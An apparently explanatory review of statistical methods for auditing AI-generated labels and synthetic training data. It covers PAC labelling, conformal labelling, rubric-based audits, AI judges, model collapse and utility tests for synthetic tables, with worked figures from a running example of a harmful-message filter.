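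Larger models needed fewer labels. On exam questions, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, good labels alone were always best. Ten of them, the fewest examples OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, already gave 92% accuracy. The model's size may be the reason, but Mallen and Belrose list other possibilities. OpenAI may have optimised its service, or its earlier training of the model may have made exam questions especially easy. Mallen and Belrose also gave the Llama models a new, untrained output layer, which they couldn't do with GPT-4o-mini.

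Today's leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so a few good examples should be even more effective on tasks they already understand. A model may already know the answer to an exam question, but whether a graphic joke counts as harmful depends on the policy of whoever runs the filter, which the model may not know even if it knows a lot about violence.

The prices also need adjusting. The small model that produced the weak labels was trained on 8,000 correct ones, which would have cost $8,000 at the stated price. That is fine for simulating a mediocre labeller, but nobody would buy weak labels that way. AI labels, however, now cost far less than a tenth as much as human ones. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, discussed below, labelling 11,451 tweets cost less than 70 cents. A person taking 57 seconds per tweet would need about 180 hours. At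 such prices, engineers can have an AI label everything and only need to decide how to divide the experts' limited time.

### How many AI labels replace one verified label

If the AI's mistakes depended only on the true class, engineers who knew the error matrix could calculate how many AI labels are worth one correct label. With the error rates of the running example, it would take about 1.85 AI labels to provide as much information as one correct label about the harmful share of a kind of message that is harmful half the time. No number of AI labels can replace correct labels in this way for the disguised requests. The AI labels 41% of them harmful, and a million more of its labels would only establish that 41% more precisely.

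Experiments with real AI labels fit this picture fairly well. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) found that four models scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1 when trained on 1,497 human labels than when trained on the same number of AI labels. Using all 11,451 AI labels, 7.6 for every human one, reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from models learning the human labellers' habits, if the same people also labelled the test set.

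*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that models trained on AI labels stopped improving earlier than models trained on human labels, and did especially badly on rare classes. They also varied more between training runs. On one dataset, the agreement between repeated runs, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 84 with human labels, 53 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter AI, and 44 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one. Both AI labellers were small, and a current model would probably do better.

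But training on a good labeller's output doesn't guarantee a good student model. *Auto-Features* (2026) used a version of Google's Gemini to label which features car adverts mention, then trained a student with 4 billion parameters on 122,772 of those labels. Against human labels, Gemini had an F1 score of 70.2 and the student 55.2. The number of labels slightly overstates the size of the training set, since they came from only 814 adverts. Of the disagreements the researchers checked between the student and the human labels, about a third came from mistakes in the human labels, so the student is better than its score suggests.

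*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a clear counterexample. Horych and colleagues used the majority vote of several AI models to label 48,330 examples of possible media bias. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on expert labels, or better, and they outperformed the AI models that produced the labels. The expert-labeled datasets were roughly ten times smaller, and voting may have removed some of the individual models' errors. If the remaining errors followed no consistent pattern, they would have partly cancelled out in training.

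### When a better labeller is worth its price

Engineers who can't afford more expert time may consider paying for a better AI. In *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, Gupta and Li (2026) tested this on a dataset of job candidates. They deleted 10% of the values, had various AI models fill them in, and fitted a linear regression that predicts programming scores. The experiment concerns missing data, but their theory also covers labels. The regression's loss was 3,354 with the original data, and the last column shows how much larger it was with the filled-in data.

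| Source of the missing values | Price for the dataset | Extra loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, simple prompt | $0.18 | 469 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, richer prompt | $0.19 | 311 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.82 | 263 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.42 | 242 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.16 | 242 |
| Average of Haiku and Sonnet | $4.58 | 227 |

Rewriting the prompt removed a third of the extra loss for less than a cent. Switching from Nano to Haiku removed less than half as much again and cost over a dollar. Sonnet cost more than twice as much as Haiku and was no better. Gupta and Li calculate that late in training, Sonnet would have been worth buying only at about $0.82, the price of Luna.

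In their theory, a labeller's random mistakes only slow training down, while its systematic mistakes limit the accuracy the model can reach. Early in training the model is far from that limit, so cheap data is good enough, and better data becomes worth its price only near the end. This is a reason to train on weak labels first and verified ones last. In their experiment, moving from Nano to Luna and then to the average of Haiku and Sonnet cost about $72, compared with $240 for using the best source throughout. However, these figures assume paying for every query during training. An engineer who labels a fixed corpus once and keeps the labels would probably save nothing by switching, since the best source cost $4.58 for the whole dataset.

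Nobody knows a labeller's systematic mistakes in advance. Gupta and Li suggest occasionally checking the model against trusted data during training and dropping a source once it stops improving the model. Frequent checks use up trusted data, while rare checks waste training on a source that no longer helps. Their guarantees assume that each check is exact, which it would not be with 400 messages. Checking against the same messages repeatedly would also gradually fit the model to them.

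### Dividing the experts' time

The best way to divide verified labels between auditing and training depends first on how well the filter's underlying model can already recognize threats and cover stories. A large model that does this well may need only a few dozen verified examples to learn the engineers' definition of harm, which leaves most of the experts' time for auditing. A small model needs far more examples. The AI can supply most of them at almost no cost, and the verified examples should then come last in training and focus on cases the AI gets wrong.

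The choice also depends on whether anyone needs to know the error rate. Engineers building a prototype that they will replace in a month could reasonably train on every verified message. If a buyer has to decide whether to accept the corpus, or a company has to report how many harmful messages its filter misses, some randomly drawn verified messages must not be used for training or for choosing between versions.

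In the running example, a second day of checking would be better than splitting the first day's work. The 400 random messages would remain the audit sample, and the experts would use the second day to check about 400 messages for training, choosing ones that two AIs disagree about or that look like disguised requests.

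## Guaranteeing a maximum error in a dataset labelled partly by AI

About 9% of the AI's labels in the running example are wrong, and a buyer might accept no more than 5%. Experts can lower the error rate by relabelling the messages the AI was least sure about. *Probably approximately correct labelling*, or PAC labelling, uses a verified sample to work out how many they must relabel. "Approximately correct" means the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays within a chosen limit, and "probably" means this happens with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

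### Setting the threshold

Candès and colleagues proposed the method, which has five steps:

1. The AI gives every item a label and an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be wrong. The score can be the AI's own statement of how unsure it is, or one minus the probability it assigns to its label.
2. Experts check a random sample.
3. For each score u, the auditor uses the sample to estimate the *accumulated error* L(u), which is the number of wrong AI labels with a score of u or less, divided by the number of items in the whole corpus.
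4. The auditor calculates an upper confidence bound for each L(u), which is too low in at most 5% of samples.
5. Starting from the lowest score, the auditor stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. Experts label every item with that score or a higher one, and the AI's labels stay on the rest.

Suppose the scores in the running example fall into five bands, and the AI's 36 known errors are spread over them as follows:

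| AI's certainty | Messages in corpus | Checked | Wrong | Accumulated error | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest | 38,000 | 150 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| High | 23,000 | 90 | 3 | 1.25% | 2.6% |
| Middle | 17,000 | 70 | 6 | 2.75% | 4.5% |
| Low | 12,000 | 50 | 8 | 4.75% | 6.9% |
| Lowest | 10,000 | 40 | 17 | 9.0% | 11.7% |

The AI's labels can stay on the first three bands, because the bound there is 4.5%. Experts have to label the other 22,000 messages, which would take one person about nine weeks, compared with forty for the whole corpus. The fourth band might have been acceptable too, since the estimate is 4.75%, but a sample of 400 is too small to rule out a true error rate above 5%.

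If the method used individual scores instead of bands, it would stop inside the fourth band, at the thirteenth error, because twelve errors in 400 checks give a bound of 4.8% and thirteen give 5.1%, which is over the 5% limit. The error rate found in the checks can therefore reach only about 3%, and the remaining two percentage points are a safety margin for the small sample. With 1,600 checks, that rate could reach just over 4%. The extra checks would take 19 hours, but the experts could then leave roughly 5,000 more messages to the AI, which would save them about 80 hours.

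### Why one bound at a time is enough

The auditor may calculate thousands of bounds, each with a 5% chance of being too low. Normally, the chance that at least one is too low would be much greater than 5%, and the auditor would need higher bounds to compensate.

PAC labelling avoids this because the accumulated error can only rise as the threshold rises, so there is a single score at which the true accumulated error first exceeds 5%. The finished dataset breaks the limit only if the auditor goes past that score, which requires a bound of 5% or less there. Such a bound would be too low, which happens in at most 5% of samples. Bounds that are too low at other scores can't take the auditor past this one.

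The guarantee holds whatever the AI's accuracy or the quality of its scores, provided that the sample is random and the experts are right. If the experts were wrong on 3% of messages, their errors on the 22,000 messages they label would add about 0.7 percentage points of error to the dataset. In the first three bands, their mistaken objections to the AI's correct labels would also use up more than two points of the error limit.

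The bounds must also be valid for small samples. When Candès and colleagues switched to the simpler textbook approximation, the 95th percentile of the error on five datasets rose to between 5.1% and 5.9%, above the 5% limit.

### How much expert work it saves

Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each dataset with the maximum error set at 5%. GPT-4o labelled the three text datasets and output its own confidence in the labels. The tasks were to decide whether an article leaned left, right or neither way, whether a headline treated global warming as a serious concern, and whether a text contained misinformation. ResNet-152, an older image classifier, labelled the photographs in ImageNet and its successor.

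| Dataset | AI labels wrong | Expert labels saved | Final error, 95th percentile | Final error with a fixed cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Media bias | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The last column shows the results of a common shortcut, keeping every AI label with an uncertainty below 10%. The error exceeded the limit on two of the three text datasets. With a stricter cut-off of 5%, the error always stayed within the limit, but this saved only 2.7% of the expert labels on misinformation. Where the 10% cut-off stayed within the limit, it saved more than PAC labelling, for example 17.8% on media bias. But nobody could have known it was safe there without checking a sample.

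The savings depend more on the uncertainty scores than on the AI's accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on misinformation than ResNet-152 was on ImageNet, yet it saved less than a third as much expert work. GPT-4o's error rate on misinformation was 18.6%, so even if its scores had been pure noise, it could have labelled a random 27% of the items and kept the error in the whole dataset to about 5%. PAC labelling saved only 18% of the expert work. The verified sample and the safety margin account for some of the difference, but GPT-4o's stated confidence evidently didn't help much. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 23%, and PAC labelling saved 60%.

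Tests with newer models gave similar results. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied PAC labelling to questions answered by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, measuring the model's uncertainty by the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. With error limited to 5%, this saved 49% of the cost on exam questions, 71% on maths problems and 44% on logic puzzles. Using the model's stated confidence instead reduced the saving on logic puzzles to 1%. These figures exclude the cost of the verified sample and count each expert answer as 32,768 tokens (word fragments), the longest answer a model could give.

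A more accurate AI should save more work, and may make the sorting unnecessary. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of messages, 400 checks would usually be enough to show that its labels as a whole meet a 5% limit. A buyer would then probably want a stricter limit, which requires a larger sample. With a limit of 0.5%, the experts would have to check 598 messages and find no errors before any of the AI's labels could stay in the dataset.

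PAC labelling is a poor choice for someone who only wants an error rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares it with prediction-powered inference for bounding how often an AI system fails when another AI judges the test sessions. PAC labelling gave slightly tighter bounds but needed more expert labels, because experts had to label the uncertain sessions as well as the random sample. Prediction-powered inference needed more sessions (8,943 compared with 6,291 in one setting).

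### Routing between AI labellers

Two AIs may be good at different items, so a *router* can learn which one to use for each. Candès and colleagues train the router to reduce the number of items whose uncertainty is above the threshold, since experts have to label those. They don't train it to pick the more accurate AI, because if one AI were always right but always unsure, the router would send it everything and experts would then relabel everything. The threshold depends on the routing, so they recalculate it at every training step. Afterwards, they apply ordinary PAC labelling to the chosen labels, so a bad router wastes expert time but doesn't break the guarantee.

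On media bias, GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of expert labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4%, and routing between them saved 41.6%. Part of the improvement may come from new uncertainty scores, which the researchers trained a model to produce along with the router, rather than from adding a second AI. They didn't report how much those scores would have helped one AI alone.

Zeng and colleagues have a fast model label the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model label those with intermediate uncertainty, and people label the rest. Compared with PAC labelling with the fast model alone, this raised the saving from 71% to 79% on maths problems and from 62% to 86% on programming tasks.

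Their guarantee is less secure than the original method's. With two thresholds, there are many pairs at which the true error first exceeds the limit, and a failed bound at any of them could lead to choosing a pair whose error is too high. The paper claims that this needs no correction, but its proof treats the pairs as a single ordered sequence. The average error was below 5% on all five datasets, but an average doesn't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit. Fixing the lower threshold in advance, using other data, would make the simple argument valid.

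### Limiting errors among the AI's own labels

PAC labelling limits the error rate of the finished dataset, which includes the experts' labels, so the error rate among the AI's labels can be much higher. On media bias, the AI supplied only about 14% of the labels, so in a run where 4.1% of all labels were wrong, nearly 30% of the AI's labels must have been wrong. This matters to anyone who can't afford experts for the uncertain items and plans to use only the AI-labelled part.

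*Conformal Labeling*, a method that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limits the share of errors among the AI labels it accepts. It compares each unchecked item with the AI's known mistakes. An item's *p-value* is roughly the share of those mistakes that have a lower uncertainty score than the item, so a small p-value suggests that the label is right. The method then accepts the largest group of most certain items for which

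(estimated share of wrong labels in the corpus × number of items × highest p-value in the group) / (number of items in the group) ≤ limit

The top line estimates how many accepted labels are wrong. In the running example, the first three bands contain 11 of the 36 known mistakes, which suggests that about 2,750 (3.5%) of their 78,000 labels are wrong. Adding the whole fourth band would raise the error rate to 5.3%, so the method would stop partway through it.

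Conformal Labeling guarantees that the error rate among accepted labels, averaged over many possible samples, stays within the limit. It adds no safety margin, so a single run can exceed the limit. In one test with a 10% limit and 1,000 verified items, 48% of runs exceeded the limit, though only a tenth of runs had an error rate above 11.4%. With 100 verified items, a tenth of runs had an error rate above 13.9%.

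| Method | Share it limits | How often the limit holds | Items it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | Wrong labels in the finished dataset | In at least 95% of samples | The corpus that supplied the sample |
| Zeng and colleagues | Expected wrong labels after routing | In at least 95% of samples, if the proof can be repaired | New items from the same source |
| Huang and colleagues | Wrong labels among accepted AI labels | On average over samples | Items from the same source as the sample |

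The methods in the first and last rows differ in how many AI labels they keep and how many of those are wrong. Huang and colleagues ran both with a 5% error limit on exam questions answered by Qwen3-32B, which got 21% of them wrong. PAC labelling kept about 62% of the AI's answers, and 6.9% of those were wrong. Conformal Labeling kept about 51%, and 4.9% of those were wrong. With CLIP, a weaker image labeller, 12.9% of the labels that PAC labelling kept were wrong.

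### Confidently wrong labels

An AI that gives wrong labels with high confidence doesn't break either guarantee, because the random sample includes such labels at their normal frequency. But it can make the methods almost useless. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the AI labels every item in one group wrongly with high confidence, and every item in another group correctly with low confidence. Unless the error limit is loose or the second group is small, the experts relabel the whole second group even though its labels were already correct.

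Suppose the AI in the running example is completely sure about the 3,350 disguised requests that it labelled harmless. A sample of 400 should contain about 13 of these, the number of errors at which PAC labelling stops. The experts would then probably have to label most of the corpus. With a sample of 1,600, these errors would fall within the limit, so the AI would keep its labels on its most certain messages, including all 3,350 mistakes. The larger sample would save the experts much work, but a filter trained on the finished dataset would still learn to let disguised requests through.

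Calibrating the uncertainty scores separately for each group can help. Candès and colleagues grouped news articles by the political leaning of their source, which raised the saving on media bias from 13.7% to 16.7%. To do the same for disguised requests, engineers would have to recognise them without expert labels.

### Errors concentrated in one group

A 5% limit on 100,000 messages allows 5,000 wrong labels. The corpus contains only 5,700 disguised requests, so nearly nine in ten of them could be mislabelled while the dataset still met its limit. The guarantee would hold, because it doesn't cover individual groups, but it would be of little use to the engineers. Conformal Labeling can also meet its limit overall while exceeding it within a group. When Huang and colleagues set a 10% limit for exam questions, the overall error rate was within the limit, but the rate for machine learning questions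 was above it.

Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this if each group has enough verified items. With PAC labelling and a 5% limit, a group needs at least 59 checks before the dataset can keep any of the AI's labels for it, even if the experts find no errors. The 400 verified messages include only about 23 disguised requests, so experts would have to label all 5,700, which would take about 90 hours. That is a reasonable amount of work to protect the most important group, if engineers can find its members.

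### A corpus that keeps growing

Adding new items to the corpus breaks the guarantee, because the proof of PAC labelling treats the corpus as fixed and the only randomness is in which items the experts check. If a forum adds 20,000 messages after the auditor has set the threshold, none of them could have been sampled. They might contain a new kind of disguised request that the AI confidently labels harmless.

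The methods that cover new items from the same source also fail if the source changes. Huang and colleagues tested this by verifying ordinary photographs and then labelling artificially brightened ones. With limits of 5% and 10%, the error rates among accepted labels reached at most 5.9% and 11.8%. This was a fairly gentle test, because a classifier tends to become less sure as pictures become harder to recognise. A new kind of disguised request could raise the error rate without making the classifier less sure.

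Repeating the procedure for each batch doesn't fully solve the problem either. With PAC labelling, each batch needs its own random sample and has its own 5% chance of exceeding the error limit, so the chance that at least one of 20 batches exceeds it could be as high as 64%. When Huang and colleagues used Conformal Labeling in repeated rounds, retraining the labelling model each time, the overall error rate was 5.6%, above the 5% limit.

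Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, adjust the thresholds continually instead. They worked on microscope slides, where the mix of cell types changes as a pathologist moves across the tissue. For each cell, the AI lists every type whose score passes a threshold. If the list has at most one type, the AI labels the cell. Otherwise, the list goes to a pathologist. Experts also check a random share of every batch, and the thresholds are adjusted based on the results. With a 10% limit, the threshold loosens nine times as much when a checked cell's true type is missing from the list as it tightens when the true type is there. The threshold therefore settles where about one list in ten misses the true type.

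Each cell type has its own cut-off, so rare types get the same protection as common ones. As long as every type keeps appearing, the share of each type's unchecked cells that the AI mislabels stays within the limit in the long run, no matter how the tissue changes. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary slides, experts checked 10% of each batch. The cumulative error stayed below the 10% limit, and up to 70% of cells needed no expert.

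This guarantee covers only the long run. After a sudden change, the AI can mislabel many items before enough checks have moved the cut-offs, and the cumulative error rate can still look low because earlier batches were labelled well. For a forum that adds 1,000 messages a week, checking a random 10% would take an expert about an hour and a half. But only about six of those 100 messages would be disguised requests, so the auditor might need months to notice that the AI had started to miss more of them.

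## Auditing AI-generated text that has no single correct answer

Suppose the engineers in the running example also want to train a chatbot, so they have an AI write a reply to each of the 100,000 messages. Experts can't check these replies against a single correct answer, because a message can have many good replies. They need a *rubric*, a fixed list of questions that splits the quality of a reply into separate judgements. Three questions might be enough here: are the facts right, does the reply do what the message asked, and is it safe?

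A single overall score would hide important failures. For example, a reply that helps with a disguised harmful request can be accurate and do exactly what the sender wanted, and fail only on safety. The rubric's questions can also conflict. Refusing a harmful request doesn't do what the sender asked, so the rubric should state that such a refusal counts as a pass.

With these rules, the experts might judge 400 random replies as follows:

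| Question | Replies that fail | 95% interval for the corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Are the facts right? | 24 | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Does it do what the message asked? | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| Is it safe? | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Fails at least one | 60 | 11.8% to 18.8% |

A buyer might accept 10% unhelpful replies but not 2% unsafe ones, so each question needs its own acceptance limit. Testing against several limits makes the buyer more likely to reject a good corpus. Three tests that each reject good corpora 5% of the time could together reject up to 15% of them.

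### An early audit with a rubric

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write training data for itself. Starting from 175 tasks written by people, it produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples of how to carry them out, each with an output and often an input. One of the researchers then judged 200 random instructions, with one random example of each:

| Part of the item | Share that passed |
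|---|---:|
| Instruction (sets a task that makes sense) | 92% |
| Input (suits the instruction) | 79% |
| Output (answers correctly) | 58% |
| All three together | 54% |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 47% to 61%. If the three kinds of fault were unrelated, only about 42% of the items would have passed every question, so the faults tend to occur in the same items. The figures also give every instruction the same weight, although an instruction with ten examples counts for more in training than an instruction with one.

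Another judge might have produced different figures. People on the project agreed only moderately when they rated the trained models' answers on a four-level scale, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of judge. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar check of AI-written instructions in Japanese. The researchers sorted 100 random items into three quality categories. Only six fell into the worst category, which was for items that broke the format or whose parts didn't make sense together. The researchers did not aim for exact factual accuracy, because they thought such data should teach a model to follow instructions. That is defensible, but it means an item could pass with a wrong answer.

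### Which earlier tools still work

Once a rubric produces yes-or-no judgements, an auditor can estimate the share of failures, set acceptance limits, and combine several judges' verdicts just as with labels. The auditor can also have an AI checker apply the rubric to all 100,000 replies, then use the experts' 400 judgements to correct the checker's average.

The engineers can't use the error matrix when training on the replies. It works for the filter because the AI can confuse only two labels. For replies, they would need to know how often the AI writes one particular reply when it should have written another. No sample could supply that for every possible pair of replies, and usually there is no single correct reply.

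Engineers can still build an error matrix for the checker's verdicts, since each reply either passes or fails. They can use it to correct an estimated failure rate, but not to fix the replies themselves. Anyone who finds a wrong label in a two-class dataset also knows the right one, but a failed reply has to be deleted or replaced. Writing a better reply takes much longer than the 57 seconds of a typical label check.

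Detectors that look for unusual labels also become less useful. If two near-identical messages have opposite labels, one label is probably wrong, but very different replies to those messages can both be good.

### When a second AI does the audit

Applying a rubric takes time and sometimes expertise, so researchers now often leave it to another AI. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, wanted to train models to base their answers on their written reasoning. For each of four collections of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one dataset of reasoning that leads to the correct answer and another of reasoning that leads to a deliberately wrong one. The researchers then drew 500 random cases from each of the eight datasets and checked them in three ways:

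- All the answers met the requirements, meaning that they were correct in the first kind of dataset and wrong in the second. For the first kind, this was certain in advance, because the researchers had already removed every case with a wrong answer.
- GPT-5.5 read each question with its reasoning and reached the intended answer in 99.0% to 100% of cases.
- GPT-5.5 judged that the reasoning supported the answer in 98.6% to 100% of cases.

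The researchers used GPT-5.5 for the audit so that DeepSeek wouldn't be checking its own work. They say the audit checks only that the reasoning fits the answer in the way their training requires, not that every piece of reasoning is correct, so the scores don't measure general quality. GPT-5.5 was asked whether the reasoning supports the answer, which bad reasoning can do. In the datasets with wrong answers, it approved at least 99.6% of the reasoning, although any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer presumably contains a mistake somewhere.

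The second check is also weaker than it looks when the intended answer is correct, because GPT-5.5 could probably answer many of the questions without reading the reasoning. The datasets with wrong answers are a better test, but even there GPT-5.5 may only have had to copy an answer stated in the reasoning.

The audit includes no human check of GPT-5.5's verdicts. Suppose a checker approves every sound case but catches only one in ten flawed ones. It would approve 99% of a dataset in which 10% of the cases are flawed, and checking 50,000 cases instead of 500 would only measure that 99% more precisely. Using a model from another company helps only partly, since models from different companies share many mistakes. Experts would have to judge a random sample of the same cases to estimate how many are flawed. Because GPT-5.5 approved nearly everything, its verdicts would add very little precision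 to that estimate.

An AI judge's scores are somewhat easier to interpret if it also scores an established dataset for comparison. In *SeRL* (2025), Qwen-3-32B rated AI-written maths instructions for completeness, clarity and usefulness, and they scored similarly to an established set of maths problems. If the judge overrates both sets equally, the comparison still holds. But it may rate AI-written text higher because of its style, and a clear, complete problem can still come with a wrong solution.

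An auditor also has to keep track of who or what made each judgement. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited synthetic Japanese recordings of care workers handing over to colleagues, along with AI-written notes of what the colleagues need to know. Reviewers checked 12 of the notes and changed eight. That 67% shouldn't be reported as the error rate for all the notes, because the 12 weren't a random sample. The database also held automatic alerts and records of errors that the researchers had planted, neither of which is a human judgement of quality.

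### Defects that no single item shows

A corpus can be bad even if every item in it is good. In an extreme case, a corpus of 100,000 copies of one excellent reply would pass any check of individual replies.

Less extreme repetition is easy to miss in a sample. Suppose the corpus contains 50,000 different replies, each of which appears twice. A sample of 400 contains 79,800 pairs of replies, and each pair has a 1 in 99,999 chance of being identical. The experts would see about 0.8 identical pairs on average, and they have a 45% chance of seeing none, even though half the corpus is redundant. A program that compares all the replies would find every exact copy within seconds.

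Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate instructions and added a new one only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below a fixed limit. It also compared the new instructions with the original 175 and counted the main verbs and their objects. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, made up 14% of the corpus, which suggests that a few kinds of task did not dominate.

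Another corpus-level defect appeared when GPT-3 wrote exercises in spotting grammatical errors. It usually wrote grammatical sentences, so the answer was nearly always "correct". Even if every answer was right, a model trained on these exercises could learn to approve any sentence. The problem was smaller when GPT-3 generated the answer first and then wrote a sentence to match it.

Missing items are the hardest to notice, because experts judge only the messages they are shown. Suppose an AI writes new messages for training the filter and never writes a disguised request. All 400 messages in the experts' sample could still be well written and correctly labelled. The only clue would be the absence of disguised requests, since 400 real messages would contain about 23. To spot the gap, the auditor needs a sample of real messages for comparison and a list of the kinds of message that matter.

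Some corpus-level checks look for overlap between training and test data. Chang and Zhu describe a corpus in which 221 recordings came from only 32 written scenarios. If recordings of one scenario were in both the training and the test data, a model could do well on the test by remembering the scenario, even though no two recordings were identical. The corpus therefore keeps all recordings of a scenario in the same split. As with any clustered sample, the number of scenarios also limits how much an audit can reveal about other scenarios.

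These checks can still miss problems, because a model can pick up some traits of the AI that wrote its training data even when the texts look harmless.

### Can verification prevent model collapse?

A lack of variety can get worse when each new model learns from text that earlier models wrote. This repeated training can lead to *model collapse*, a decline in which rare kinds of text usually disappear first. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 texts by the previous one, and one in 1,000 texts that a model writes is, on average, of some rare kind. There is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 texts will include none of that kind, leaving later models with no examples of it to learn from.

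An average quality score is a poor warning of this. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which the rarest data disappears entirely rather than shrinking in proportion to the rest, and in which language models stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate. The paper also notes that studies of collapse describe how it unfolds but provide no test for whether a given corpus is safe to use.

According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research found that whether collapse occurs depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains in the mix, and how the amount of training data changes over time. Other researchers have asked whether filtering out the bad synthetic data is enough.

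Filtering can work because a model often generates good answers without ranking them highest. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. At least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of problems, but the answer it ranked most likely was that accurate for only 19.2%. A verifier that picks out the better answers could therefore improve substantially on the model's own ranking.

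The same paper proves when filtering is good enough in a simplified setting. Suppose an AI mislabels a share p of the items, and a verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept items becomes perfect if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as requiring that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among the kept items. For example, if 60% of the labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the limit is 67%. The classifier succeeds because, of every 100 items, the verifier keeps 32 with correct labels and 24 with wrong ones. If p, the share of wrong labels, is above the limit, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. The jump from total failure to perfection comes from assuming unlimited data.

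The theorem describes the verifier with only two rates, so it has the same weakness as a single error matrix. A verifier can approve far more correct labels than wrong ones overall and still approve nearly every wrong label on disguised requests. Wrong labels could then outnumber correct ones among those requests.

Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on the eigenvalue problems and on news summaries by Llama-2. In both cases, training on unfiltered output gave a worse model than the one that produced it, while training on filtered output could give a better one. But a stronger model wasn't always a better verifier. Letting the newer Llama-3 choose among Llama-2's summaries led to worse results than letting Llama-2 choose among them itself.

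These results concern a single round of training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds in which a model writes data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on the rest. In their mathematical model, the verifier accepts data that is close enough to its own beliefs. Filtering makes the model's estimates less noisy but pulls them towards those beliefs, which they eventually match. Stricter filtering changes how fast this happens but not the end point.

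Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 13, and the verifier's beliefs centre on 9. As the model's estimate falls towards 9, it improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse. If the developers evaluate it after a few rounds, they will see only the improvement.

In one experiment, a small image model learned to generate handwritten digits from 500 real images and then retrained on its own output for 40 rounds. With a verifier, its digits became clearer and eventually looked similar to those of a model trained on 60,000 real images, but without one they degenerated badly. The theory predicts that later rounds of verified training can stop helping or do harm, and the experiments confirmed this. The largest model in these experiments had 135 million parameters, so it isn't clear how many rounds a leading model would take to drift noticeably.

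A verifier can also reduce variety if its data covers only part of the field. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that have little data and judge synthetic data by how well it matches their own. For example, if a forum with few disguised requests accepted only messages similar to its own, it would filter out most of the disguised requests an AI wrote. The paper's analysis finds that such selection steadily reduces diversity and pushes the model towards collapse.

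Verification is useful despite these problems. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data was much better for training than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. The evidence supports filtering synthetic data for a round or two with a verifier that has information the model lacks. For repeated training, developers should also keep adding real data, which can restore rare items that never reach the verifier.

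### Testing a corpus by what it is for

An auditor can avoid rubrics by testing whether a corpus works for its intended purpose. Opoku and Banahene (2026) developed such a test in *AuditLock* for synthetic tables, in which invented records stand in for confidential ones. For example, a statistical office might publish a table of invented people for researchers to use instead of the real census records.

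The test trains the same model twice, once on real records and once on synthetic ones, and compares the two versions on real records that neither has seen. These records are the audit sample. Before opening it, the office fixes the intended use, the synthetic tables to be tested, the analyses, and the largest acceptable gap in performance for each analysis. A synthetic table passes an analysis only if

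|measured gap| + margin of error ≤ tolerance

If the office looks at the audit sample once, the simplest version of the margin is

B × √(2 ln(2k/0.05)/n)

where n is the number of audit records, k is the number of tables multiplied by the number of analyses, and B is the largest gap possible on a single record. With 95% probability, the true gaps are all within this margin of the measured ones, so the office can test several tables and publish the best without weakening the guarantee.

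Engineers could use the same test on AI-written messages by training one filter on them and another on real messages. If they compared three AI-written corpora in four analyses, with errors counted as 1 and correct answers as 0, the margin on 400 verified messages would be almost 18 percentage points. With a tolerance of two points, even a perfect corpus would need about 123,000 verified messages to be guaranteed a 95% chance of passing. Opoku and Banahene also derive margins that account for how much the results vary. On one dataset, these were 2.5 to 7.2 times narrower, but 400 messages would still be too few for a strict tolerance.

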